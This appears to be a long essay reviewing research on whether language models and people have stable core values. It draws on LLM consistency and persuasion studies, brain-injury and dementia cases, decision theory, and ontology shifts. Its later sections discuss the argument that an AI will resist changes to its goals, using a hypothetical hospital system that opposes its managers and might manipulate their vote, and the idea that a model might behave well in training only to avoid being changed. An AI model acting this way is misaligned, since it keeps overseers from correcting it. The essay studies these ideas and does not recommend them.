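|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 41.8% |

Mistral-7B appeared perfectly steady on the portraits when it chose from fixed options, but not when it answered in its own words. Even its fixed choices matched the original ones only about a fifth of the time after small changes to the questions, such as paraphrases and spelling mistakes, although it repeated each new answer consistently. GLM4-9B shows that the measure can also exaggerate change. A move of one point on a six-point scale counts as a change, so a model could score 100 per cent while its opinions barely moved. The low figures for free text are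 also hard to interpret, because the models sometimes repeated the question instead of taking a position.

To test the models under pressure, Du and colleagues had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's answer for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice of action after a single round in 91.9 per cent of the scenarios. It also tended to choose whichever option came second, so when the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, its choice of action matched the original only 36 per cent of the time. The models' stated confidence had little relation to how consistently they answered.

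### A model's values as a distribution

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models and argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that the models have stable values that don't show in single answers. Each model answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities, in 625 contexts. The contexts combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and compared them with those of about 95,000 people.

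They treat the scores as the joint result of a model's weights (the numbers that developers adjust in training), the context and any reasoning before the answer. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while benevolence and universalism (a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) stayed largely the same. Reasoning before answering changed the average scores only slightly, and the largest rise was 0.056, for hedonism. It also made the models 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13 per cent more responsive to risk.

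Zhang and colleagues describe this as variation around a narrow core that becomes firmer as models grow more capable. The evidence that it becomes firmer is mixed. In their sample of leading models, the closed models' answers had a higher average dispersion (0.159) than those of the smaller open models (0.110), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.480. Part of their case for a rigid core also comes from a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer, which a model could do without valuing anything.

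They also tried to predict how hard each value would be to change in two small models. They classed some values as movable by a prompt and others as needing further training, then checked the predictions on a second set of data. All 12 predictions that a prompt would be enough were correct. But four of the five values classed as needing training also moved with a prompt, so values that looked deeply rooted in one test were often easy to shift in another.

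### Whether a stable distribution is a core

A distribution like this can easily pass the test of persistence, because the same contexts will produce the same spread of answers as long as nobody changes the model's weights. But persistence alone doesn't show that a model has values, since a loaded die also has a stable distribution. The distribution also depends on which contexts are included. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs, and a model used mostly by nurses will get a different mix. People partly choose their own situations, as when someone who values quiet avoids parties, so a stable distribution in Fleeson's data may reflect a person's values in a way that a model's scores on a fixed set of questions don't.

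An average explains very little about why a model gave a particular answer. The rule connecting contexts to answers explains more, and resembles the patterns that Mischel and Shoda found in children. But a rule can include habits that nobody would call values, like Llama-3-8B's preference for the second option. Variation counts as a value only if it makes sense given something the agent is trying to achieve. Ward and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If the model switches to recommending aspirin when the user says an ambulance is already coming, its different replies are evidence of a single aim. Similarly, the night nurse's drug log may look uneven if the nurse gives a sedative to one patient and refuses it to the next out of the same concern for both.

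None of these studies tests endorsement directly. The closest is the persuasion experiment by Du and colleagues, but a model that changes its answer after one round may only be yielding to pressure. A better test would be to show a model two of its own conflicting answers and ask which it endorses, then repeat this with different wordings and with the answers in both orders. A model that kept choosing the same side would have something more like a core than its scattered answers suggest. If its choice varied as much as the original answers had, the sceptics would be right that this model has no single core.

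## What remains when memory, reasoning or feeling is lost

Brain injury and dementia sometimes come close to taking away a person's feelings while leaving their beliefs in place, which experimenters can't do to healthy people. If lasting values consist of wants and feelings, as Hume and Schopenhauer thought, people who lose much of their emotional response should change in character even if they reason as well as before. If values consist of judgements about what is worth doing, those people should stay much the same, and people who lose the ability to reason should change. Memory loss is a useful comparison because it takes away many beliefs, including most of a person's evidence about what they are like.

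### Memory

After a head injury, a university student known as W.J. could not recall anything from the previous six months, which included her first semester. Five days after the injury, she rated how well a list of traits described her at university. She did the same three weeks later, when her memory had returned, and the two sets of ratings agreed. While she had amnesia, her ratings of herself at university and at high school were only weakly related, so she wasn't just describing herself as she remembered being in high school.

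Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) review her case alongside more severe ones in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. lost every memory of particular events in his life but kept most of his general knowledge. His personality also changed. More than ten years later, his ratings of himself matched his mother's ratings of him at that time, but not her ratings of him before the accident. He therefore knew his changed personality without remembering anything he had done since the accident. After a cardiac arrest, D.B. could not recall a single event from his life and had lost some general knowledge too. He still rated himself much as his daughter rated him, although his ratings of her no longer matched her ratings of herself.

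These patients could know their own traits without remembering the events that showed them. K.C.'s case complicates the separate question of whether the traits themselves survive amnesia. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) report in *Memory as Social Glue* that he was thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident and became polite, friendly and rather reserved. Amnesia might have made him reserved, since it is hard to chat when you can't remember last week. But the accident also damaged several brain regions, including his amygdala, which is important for emotion.

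Another of their patients, D.A., makes both explanations less certain. Encephalitis destroyed tissue in his hippocampus (which is essential for remembering events), his amygdala and part of his frontal lobes, yet he is still warm and gregarious and jokes about his bad memory. His case is good evidence that character can persist when memory fails. It also shows that damage to the amygdala doesn't always make people withdrawn, though D.A.'s injuries were worse on the right side of the brain and K.C.'s amygdala damage was worse on the left. Two cases are too few to establish which of K.C.'s injuries changed him.

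K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, showed the opposite pattern to K.C. She rated herself as the person her daughter and son-in-law remembered, not the person her daughter and caregiver now saw. Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, explains the difference by proposing that people store summaries of their traits as general facts, and that K.C. could still add new facts while K.R. could not. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest instead that patients with amnesia judge their traits by imagining a situation and noticing how they feel inclined to act. K.R. might have done this correctly but failed to see how her behaviour would strike other people. As support, they note that patients with early frontotemporal dementia usually have fairly good memories but don't notice dramatic changes in their own personalities.

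On either explanation, K.R.'s case is a problem for the view that values lie in an agent's conception of itself. Her self-image persisted but no longer explained her conduct. Asking whether she felt like the same person would not have helped either. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, argues that the feeling of being the same person over time does not rest on evidence, so she could have kept that feeling through almost any change.

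### Feeling

The best-known patient who seemed to lose feeling but not reasoning is E.V.R. He managed the accounts of a home-building firm, was happily married with two children, and was a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour, and he was left with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His intelligence stayed normal, but he put all his savings into a business with a colleague the firm had fired, despite warnings from family and friends, and went bankrupt (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023, *Economic and social values in the brain*). He lost a series of jobs and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

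Yet E.V.R. did well on tests of social knowledge and moral reasoning. This seems to be strong evidence that wants and feelings come first, because he still knew how to behave but that knowledge no longer explained what he did. A defender of Scanlon's view could reply that knowing which answer is right differs from treating it as a reason. E.V.R. may have been able to say that a person should listen to his friends' warnings without counting their warnings as a reason to keep his money. He also made many plain misjudgements. He trusted a disreputable partner and couldn't choose a restaurant, but he may have cared about money and dinner as much as anyone.

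The injury did not simply remove feeling either. Messimeris and colleagues found little evidence that patients with ventromedial damage lose the ability to enjoy things. In a gambling task, they took normal pleasure in winning. They had more trouble updating how much they valued something. After eating their fill of a food, they kept choosing items they had learned to associate with it. When they faced the same choice repeatedly, their preferences varied more than other people's. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes adults with this damage as emotionally blunted overall but prone to outbursts, often when frustrated. These findings fit Byrnes's model, in which people act on learned attractions to thoughts, better than they fit a simple loss of feeling. But updating those attractions takes information as well as emotion.

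Doctors call lasting antisocial change after a brain injury acquired sociopathy. De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019), in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, searched the medical literature and found only 85 cases. They chose the cases by behaviour, so the total doesn't show how often brain injuries cause this change. Other researchers have described patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who did not become antisocial. E.V.R. is therefore an example of what can happen, but he may not be typical.

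A few of the 85 cases bear on endorsement. One man with a frontal tumour acted on a sexual interest in children while knowing this was wrong, and said that "the pleasure principle overrode" his restraint. The urges went away when surgeons removed the tumour. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he had a judgement that opposed his conduct but did not control it. His recovery also suggests his former restraint was not permanently lost. However, he probably had some of the interest before the tumour. Several other patients in the survey also showed a striking lack of insight into their behaviour, and people can't take sides in an inner conflict they don't notice.

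### Choosing to empathise

If damage like E.V.R.'s takes away concern for other people, patients should avoid chances to share other people's feelings. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* with 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose one of two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. Depending on the deck, they were told either to write about what the child was feeling or to describe how the child looked.

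The ventromedial patients chose the deck about feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the other patients and 37 per cent for the healthy group. These differences were not significant. In a second task, participants could report either their own reaction to a picture or another person's. All three groups chose the other person about a third of the time. Healthy people found it harder to write about the refugees' feelings than about their appearance, but the ventromedial patients reported no clear difference.

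This is weak evidence against the idea that the injury simply removes the wish to understand others, because the study was small enough to miss a moderate difference and participants gave up nothing by choosing a deck. Scheffer and colleagues point out that such patients can "talk a good game" in a laboratory and then fail to help anyone outside it. They also cite an experiment in which participants overheard someone describing a personal tragedy before dividing money with a partner. Participants without ventromedial damage gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with the damage did not.

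For the explanation test, the findings about money matter more than those about cards. If a nurse with this injury readily discussed how a frightened patient felt but did nothing to comfort the patient, most of us would doubt that the nurse still cared. We could not be sure, because the nurse might want to help but not recognise when help is needed. This is plausible because patients with ventromedial damage often have difficulty reading fear and disgust in faces.

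### Injury in early childhood

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two patients who, unlike E.V.R. with his 35 years, had almost no time to learn how people should treat one another before their brains were damaged. F.D. suffered damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex at 15 months, and M.L. to the right side at three months. By the age of three, F.D. hardly responded to punishment. She later lied and stole, and she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. M.L. had a high IQ but lost several jobs, and his parents saw little guilt, empathy or fear in him.

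Anderson and colleagues found that, unlike E.V.R., both of them also reasoned poorly about moral questions as adults. The contrast suggests that children need working emotional responses to acquire moral standards, even if adults can still state those standards without them. Children learn much less from being scolded, or from seeing another child cry, if they feel nothing when it happens.

That supports Hume's side, since it would mean that people need feeling to develop judgement. But it doesn't follow that an adult's standards consist of feelings. Most children need a teacher to learn arithmetic, and they can still do sums when the teacher has gone. The contrast bears only indirectly on the explanation test, because it concerns what explains people's standards rather than their actions. It also rests on very few people, and an early injury that makes punishment ineffective could interfere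 with many kinds of learning. Williams, Wood and colleagues (2020) note in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* that even subtle problems after a childhood brain injury can widely affect how someone matures and develops socially.

### Two kinds of dementia

Dementia offers larger groups of patients than brain injury does, and it lets researchers compare early changes in emotion with early loss of memory, which injuries rarely allow. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and changes emotion and social conduct early on. Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first and reasoning later. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, of which 12 included patients with the behavioural form and seven included patients with Alzheimer's.

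One of these studies compared 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the usual moral rules, but the frontotemporal patients differed in the quick, emotional judgements that most people make about harming someone directly. In a smaller study, frontotemporal patients were more willing than others to harm one person with their own hands to save several, and their bodies showed less arousal as they decided. Patients with Alzheimer's did worse than healthy people in an interview about moral problems, and those with poor abstract reasoning tended to score worst. But they generally kept their aversion to hurting people.

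So one disease seems to spare the rules and dull the reaction, while the other does roughly the reverse. This supports the view that feelings do most to keep people decent, and it is better evidence than E.V.R. because it doesn't depend on one man and each disease serves as a check on the other. It bears mainly on persistence, since it shows which capacities last. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because willingness to push a man off a footbridge in a hypothetical case is a poor guide to how someone treats a spouse.

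The studies also disagree more than this summary suggests. In one, 26 patients with the behavioural form made much the same decisions as other people, but 61.5 per cent said they felt "extremely good" after a difficult decision. This cheerfulness was greatest in patients who knew less about social norms, so their knowledge had not been spared. Other studies found changes in judgement itself. Patients were too lenient towards people who tried to cause harm and failed, and too harsh towards people who caused it by accident. Someone who believes in the priority of judgement would count this failure to weigh intentions properly as a damaged standard.

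One case even points the other way. A man called Mr U, in the early stages of the behavioural form, had lost much of his empathy and ability to recognise emotions, but he still reasoned about moral dilemmas in an impartial and altruistic way. Seven other patients explained their choices by appealing to kindness and rules. Perhaps they were repeating what they had always said, or perhaps some people's concern for others survives as a principle after the warmth has faded. Eight people are too few to tell us which explanation is right, but their cases should make us hesitate to read every decision to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of coldness.

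### Whether relatives see the same person

Relatives see everyday conduct that laboratory tests miss. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients, mostly spouses, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had ALS, which mainly destroys control of movement. The relatives reported the patient's symptoms and rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, and 15 traits with little moral content. They also answered four questions about identity and one about daily life. The table shows their average answers.

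| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Relative still knows who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Depth of the changes (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Patient seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Difficulty with daily activities (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

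On the four identity questions combined, patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed more changed than those with ALS by 1.54 standard deviations, a very large difference. The gap was 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS, and 0.45 between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's. The diseases were about equally disabling, so disability doesn't explain these gaps.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of change mattered when the others stayed the same. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 in perceived identity change, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

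Memory counted for surprisingly little, but a separate study of carers, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, also found no link between a partner's memory problems and how continuous the relationship felt. Alzheimer's also affects more than memory. *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* notes that the husband of the first patient Alois Alzheimer described had noticed paranoia and aggression. Changes like these, rather than forgetfulness, may be why relatives found Alzheimer's patients more altered than patients with ALS.

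The 0.73 figure is probably too high, because the same relative supplied both ratings. A woman who feels that she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was and judge him more harshly now. People also tend to assign whatever they approve of to someone's true self, as Strohminger and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier. A husband who turns cruel may therefore seem to be gone, while one who was always cruel and turns gentle might seem to have finally become himself. The survey measured persistence as relatives perceived it and included no questions for the patients, so it has no bearing on what the patients would endorse.

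### Sameness and similarity

Strohminger and Nichols had already found the same pattern in 2014, in five experiments with imaginary cases. People said that someone who lost honesty or empathy was less the same person than someone who lost memories, preferences or desires. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that such answers concern similarity rather than identity. Identical twins are very similar but are two different people. A man who loses his conscience in an accident becomes very unlike his old self, yet he still owes his debts. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika had made a related point about memory, using two Lithuanian phrases, one for being the very same thing and one for being the same in kind. When the wording made this distinction clear, people were more willing to say that someone who had lost their memories was still the same person.

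Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, answered Starmans and Bloom with an experiment. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. In one version, nothing else changed. In the others, both patients lost either all their memories or their moral conscience. When nothing else changed, 18 per cent of participants thought that neither patient was really the person they loved, compared with 32 per cent after the loss of memory and 40 per cent after the loss of conscience. When only one patient could live, participants were also more likely to save neither if both had lost their conscience. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking about more than similarity, because the loss also affected what they felt they owed the patient. But people may also feel that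 they owe less to someone who has become callous, whoever that person is.

Starmans and Bloom's objection matters less for the question of where values lie than it first seems to, because we want to measure similarity of character, and an agent's values can change completely while it remains the same individual. A more serious problem is that "conscience" covers too much. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, the patients who lost it no longer cared about the people they used to love, felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture them, and could not tell right from wrong. A Humean would focus on the first two losses, while a follower of Scanlon would focus on the third.

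The traits in the survey of relatives raise the same problem. Honesty involves both a dislike of deceiving people and a view about what counts as deception and when it matters. If a woman reports that her husband has become dishonest, his illness may have damaged either the dislike or the view.

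## Whether goals stay fixed as an agent learns

Learning ought to change people's beliefs, but it is less clear whether it should also change their goals. Decision theory describes an ideal agent whose goals never change in response to evidence.

This agent's goal is a list of utilities, numbers for how much it wants each possible outcome. The agent also has a probability for each outcome, given each action it could take. To rate an action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. When it learns something, it revises its probabilities by Bayesian updating, the rule Lewis used in his argument against desire as belief, but it has no rule for revising its utilities.

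Suppose such an agent has to choose between two antibiotics. Curing the patient has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0. Drug A cures 80 per cent of ordinary infections but only 20 per cent of resistant ones, and drug B cures 60 per cent of both. One infection in five is resistant, so the agent prescribes drug A, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, against 0.6 for drug B.

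Then a laboratory test comes back positive for resistance. The test detects 90 per cent of resistant infections and gives a false positive for 10 per cent of ordinary ones. Before the test, the probability of a true positive was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a false positive was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of resistance is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

| | Before the test | After the test |
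|---|---|---|
| Probability of resistance | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Expected utility of drug A | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Expected utility of drug B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Utility of a cure | 1 | 1 |
| Choice | A | B |

The agent now prescribes B for the same reason it prescribed A, much as the night nurse gave up the sedative out of the same concern for patients. But the model assumes that goals are stable, so it isn't evidence that they are. Whoever sets it up puts everything that evidence can change into the probabilities and leaves the rest as utilities. They also have to choose the outcomes carefully, because if the agent had attached a utility to "the patient takes drug A", the test result would have given it a reason to change that utility.

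### Why an agent might protect its goals

Evidence can't change the ideal agent's utilities, but a programmer can. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would usually try to prevent this, and Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. It goes roughly like this:

- An agent chooses actions by how well it expects their results to serve its present goal.
- What the agent does later will depend on the goal it has then.
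- If it has a different goal then, it will usually do less for the present one.
- So, other things being equal, it will act now to keep its present goal.

Suppose a hospital system's only goal is to cure patients, and it expects to cure 100 next year. Its managers propose replacing that goal with saving money. The system would then save £600,000 and cure 40 patients, which would be an excellent result by the new goal. But it has to assess the proposal by its present goal, which gives no weight to money. Since the change would mean 60 fewer patients cured, the system has a reason to oppose it, even if it doesn't fear change or wish to survive.

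When other things are not equal, the system may have reason to accept the change. If the managers offered to pay for 80 extra cures in return, accepting would score 120, so the system should agree. Parfit's young nobleman reasons similarly when he judges his future conservatism by his present socialism.

This reasoning causes trouble for a system that is supposed to learn its values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that learning future values can conflict with following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning process. The hospital system might arrange for the managers to vote while the finance director is on holiday. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. The hospital system's designers could make it indifferent by crediting it with the 60 cures it would lose by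 changing, so that both options score 100. It would then have no reason to resist the managers, but also no reason to warn them if they were about to make a mistake.

### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

The argument needs several conditions besides intelligence. The agent's goal has to concern results in the world, including results that come after the goal changes. A system that cared only about not lying in its present conversation would lose nothing by having a different rule tomorrow. The goal must also be definite enough to rank possible futures. The agent must be able to predict how a change to its goal would affect its conduct, and must have some way to prevent the change. Finally, the change must not serve the existing goal, as it might for someone who aspires to values they don't yet have, or for a system that wants whatever its developers would want it to want.

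Heylighen would deny that networks have definite enough goals. He argues that the mechanisms by which living things tell good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function could replace them. He thinks value systems are mostly implicit and too complex to write as a formula. This is a good reason to doubt that a network trained on human writing has a definite list of utilities. But the argument doesn't depend on such a list, because a system with only a rough preference for honest successors over dishonest ones would still have some reason to resist becoming dishonest.

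Heylighen also finds it reassuring that AI lacks the drive of living things to maintain themselves, and so does not value its own survival or growth at the expense of others. This does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because the hospital system opposed the change without any such drive.

Steven Byrnes raises a different doubt in *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks that when a language model produces text that forms part of a skilful plan, it almost always does so because a human would produce such text in similar circumstances. He thinks a more brain-like AI would produce the text as part of an explicit plan it wanted to carry out. If he is right about language models, they will defend their goals about as often as the people they imitate would, and people often accept that they will change.

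Byrnes expects explicit planning to matter much more in future systems, and developers already train models on long tasks that reward them for sticking to a goal until they finish. But these tasks involve many different goals, so they may teach a model to protect whatever goal a user has given it for the current task, rather than a lasting goal of its own. A model that met all the conditions might behave well during training just to avoid being changed. Present networks probably meet the conditions only in part, and will come closer as developers train them to plan further ahead.

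### When the categories change

The ideal agent also needs a fixed list of possible outcomes. The laboratory test moved probability between outcomes the agent already recognised. But sometimes learning changes the basic categories an agent uses to describe the world. This is called an ontology shift, and the agent then needs to restate its goals in the new categories.

Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, its goal may refer to things that are not in its new description of the world.

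The agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because it will have inputs whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Developers care about what an agent does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. The old model of the world has a list of states with a utility for each, and the new model has a different list. A mapping, φ, gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

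U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t|s) × U_old(t)

De Blanc finds φ by looking for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a computer to search for the translations with the smallest total divergence.

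He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best mapping found in ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would be worth about 1.5, although the agent previously had no attitude towards it.

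De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation if there are many. The corridor is also an easy case, because the two models have nearly the same structure.

A harder case is a medical agent that gives "alive" a value of 1 and "dead" a value of 0. It then adopts a model with a third state, "cryopreserved", for patients whom doctors have frozen in the hope of reviving them. Suppose the mapping matches "cryopreserved" to "alive" with weight w and to "dead" with weight 1 − w. The value of "cryopreserved" is then w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0, which equals w.

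The agent can't work out from its old goal what w should be. A frozen patient doesn't breathe or respond, so w will be close to 0 if the agent goes by what it can observe. But doctors might revive a frozen patient and can't revive a dead one, so w will be higher if the agent goes by what could happen next. De Blanc's formula adds up both sorts of mismatch, but the old goal doesn't determine how much each should count.

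Suppose the agent can either freeze a patient or order an operation with a 30 per cent chance of survival, which has an expected utility of 0.3. It should operate if w is 0.1 and freeze the patient if w is 0.5. Two agents with the same original goal, evidence and new model could therefore make opposite choices if they use different values of w.

If the agent cared only about whether the patient is alive in a hundred years, w would just be the probability of revival, and ordinary updating would be enough. But if it also cares about the patient being alive in the meantime, it could know that the chance of revival is exactly 20 per cent and still have to decide what being frozen is worth. To decide that, it has to judge what made being alive valuable. This is a problem for the view that an agent's core is what it wants, since a perfectly preserved want may not determine what the agent should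 do after an ontology shift. Scanlon would say that the agent needs a view about its reasons.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes his later work on extending concepts to new cases. A car painted an unfamiliar colour is an easy case, because it is obviously still a car. Extreme ontology changes are hard cases, and he says it can be really unclear what to do about them. He considers this problem central to AI safety and relates it to Nate Soares's idea that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to new situations much more easily than its values do.

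### Which values survive

In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers whether values stay fixed as people and machines learn. He thinks some values are hard to keep once we understand them deeply. For example, a woman who disapproves of betting may realise that everything she does is a kind of bet, and a man who values faith in God may stop believing God exists.

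Ngo has similar doubts about happiness. If happiness signals that things have gone better than expected, and so helps us adjust what we do next, then producing it deliberately would interfere with acting effectively. He suggests that a complete understanding of minds might have little use for the concept. One reader replied that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is part of useful descriptions of people. That seems right, since we still talk about chairs even though physics doesn't mention them.

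Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who start with very similar values and end up with very different ones. Both think it is wrong to coerce anyone. Both then come to see the mind as made up of parts that can put pressure on one another, for instance by causing strong guilt. One decides that the rule applies only to other people, and keeps forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that she shouldn't coerce herself either, and lets her conscience pressure her less. Ngo doubts that there is only one reasonable answer. Like the medical agents, these two people share an old value and a new view of the world, but differ on how the value applies given that view.

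In the discussion of Ngo's post, Thane Ruthenis argues that real values survive every ontology shift. Someone who values faith for its own sake will refuse to give it up. Other believers valued something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose, and can pursue it directly after losing their faith. Others wanted the truth and thought that God existed. Ruthenis compares them to a boy who looks forward to a cake and comes home to find that his mother was too busy to bake it. The boy's values haven't changed, and he could bake a cake himself.

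Another reader objected that God is not like a cake, since many believers think God is what makes other things good. A third reader said that when a believer loses faith, one agent dies and a new one takes over the same person. Ruthenis answered that something has to guide the person in rebuilding their worldview, and that their real values show in this rebuilding.

That is plausible, and many people who lose their religion still care about the same friends and causes. But Ruthenis also suggests that we might define values as whatever survives an ontology shift. No convert could then be a counterexample to his claim, and Schopenhauer's claim that character never changes has the same weakness. A fair test would record what believers value most while they still believe, then ask those who later lose their faith the same question.

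A different reply is that the real core is a set of feelings that never referred to the old categories. People want to feel loved, safe and competent. These feelings might begin with simple patterns in experience, such as a carer's smile. The brain might also keep them separate from most of our beliefs, since it would be dangerous if people could easily persuade themselves that they were loved by someone planning to kill them. This would explain why physics students still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics.

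The reply has the same drawback as tying an artificial agent's goal to its own inputs. A mother whose son is missing wants him to be safe, and would probably refuse a pill that only made her feel that he was. The feeling may persist, but it isn't the goal she endorses. Feelings also depend on categories more than the reply implies. An adult feels loved when a partner does certain things, and has had to learn which things count.

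### Memory and reflection in deployed models

When an AI system learns on the job, the question of whether its goals stay fixed may arise while people are using it. Seth Herd, who moved from neuroscience to AI alignment (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend), argues this in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). He compares a language model without lasting memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. Companies therefore have good reason to give their systems memory. They can summarise earlier work in the text the model reads, store notes for the model to look up, or train the model further on what it has learned.

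Most of what such a system remembers will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But suppose its developers trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and it later concludes that some animals or AI systems are people and stores this as a new belief. It may keep the same values but apply them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian on learning that meat comes from killing animals.

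Herd also expects systems to reason about their goals. To finish a long task, an agent has to keep asking what each step is for, and it may go on to ask why it follows its user's instructions at all. If it stores its answer, a single line of thought could have lasting effects. Reflection could also lead an agent to settle the conflicts between its values, a process he calls "value crystallization". He thinks the result could be good or bad and is hard to predict.

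Omohundro and Bostrom's argument offers limited protection here. The hospital system has a reason to stop its managers from replacing its goal. But if it is working out who counts as a patient, it will see this as understanding its goal better, which helps it pursue that goal.

One objection is that the child's values may not have changed. She may have cared about animals all along and only learned a fact about meat. Herd can accept this, because he is talking about alignment in practice. His argument is little evidence that wants change as agents learn, but it does show that stable wants may not make an agent predictable. A system that cares about people but has become convinced that everyone on the ward is an impostor could be as dangerous as one that doesn't care about people.

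Another objection is that people reinterpret their ideals throughout their lives and mostly remain decent. Herd thinks people have an advantage over language models because the brain mechanisms behind empathy keep working whatever a person concludes, and models have no equivalent. But models have learned from a great deal of writing by decent people about who deserves concern, so their conclusions need not be arbitrary.

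Developers could also check new memories before a system stores them, which should be easiest when the memories are text. The writer Gwern, commenting on Herd's essay, judged that ChatGPT's memory in 2025 worked by looking up and summarising old conversations, without retraining the model for each user. Anyone can read or delete such notes, whereas further training changes the network itself. Herd favours such checks but doubts that developers can neatly separate dangerous learning from useful learning. For example, an assistant in a veterinary practice may need to think carefully about what animals are owed.

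There was little evidence for his view in 2025. He mentions reports of chatbots that began to call themselves "Nova", claimed to be self-aware and said they wanted to survive, but he calls the reports noisy. He also says researchers could test the idea straight away by giving a model a simple memory and watching what it came to believe.

### How far stated beliefs move

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested a simpler version, in which the only memory was the text of the current session. They asked models a question, had them debate it with another model or read about it, and then asked again. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, such as requests that some models would answer and others would refuse. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases,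 or 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it with facts.

The researchers also had the models choose actions that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. For the reading test, they used 51 questions about politics and gave the models up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors. The table shows how often each model changed its position.

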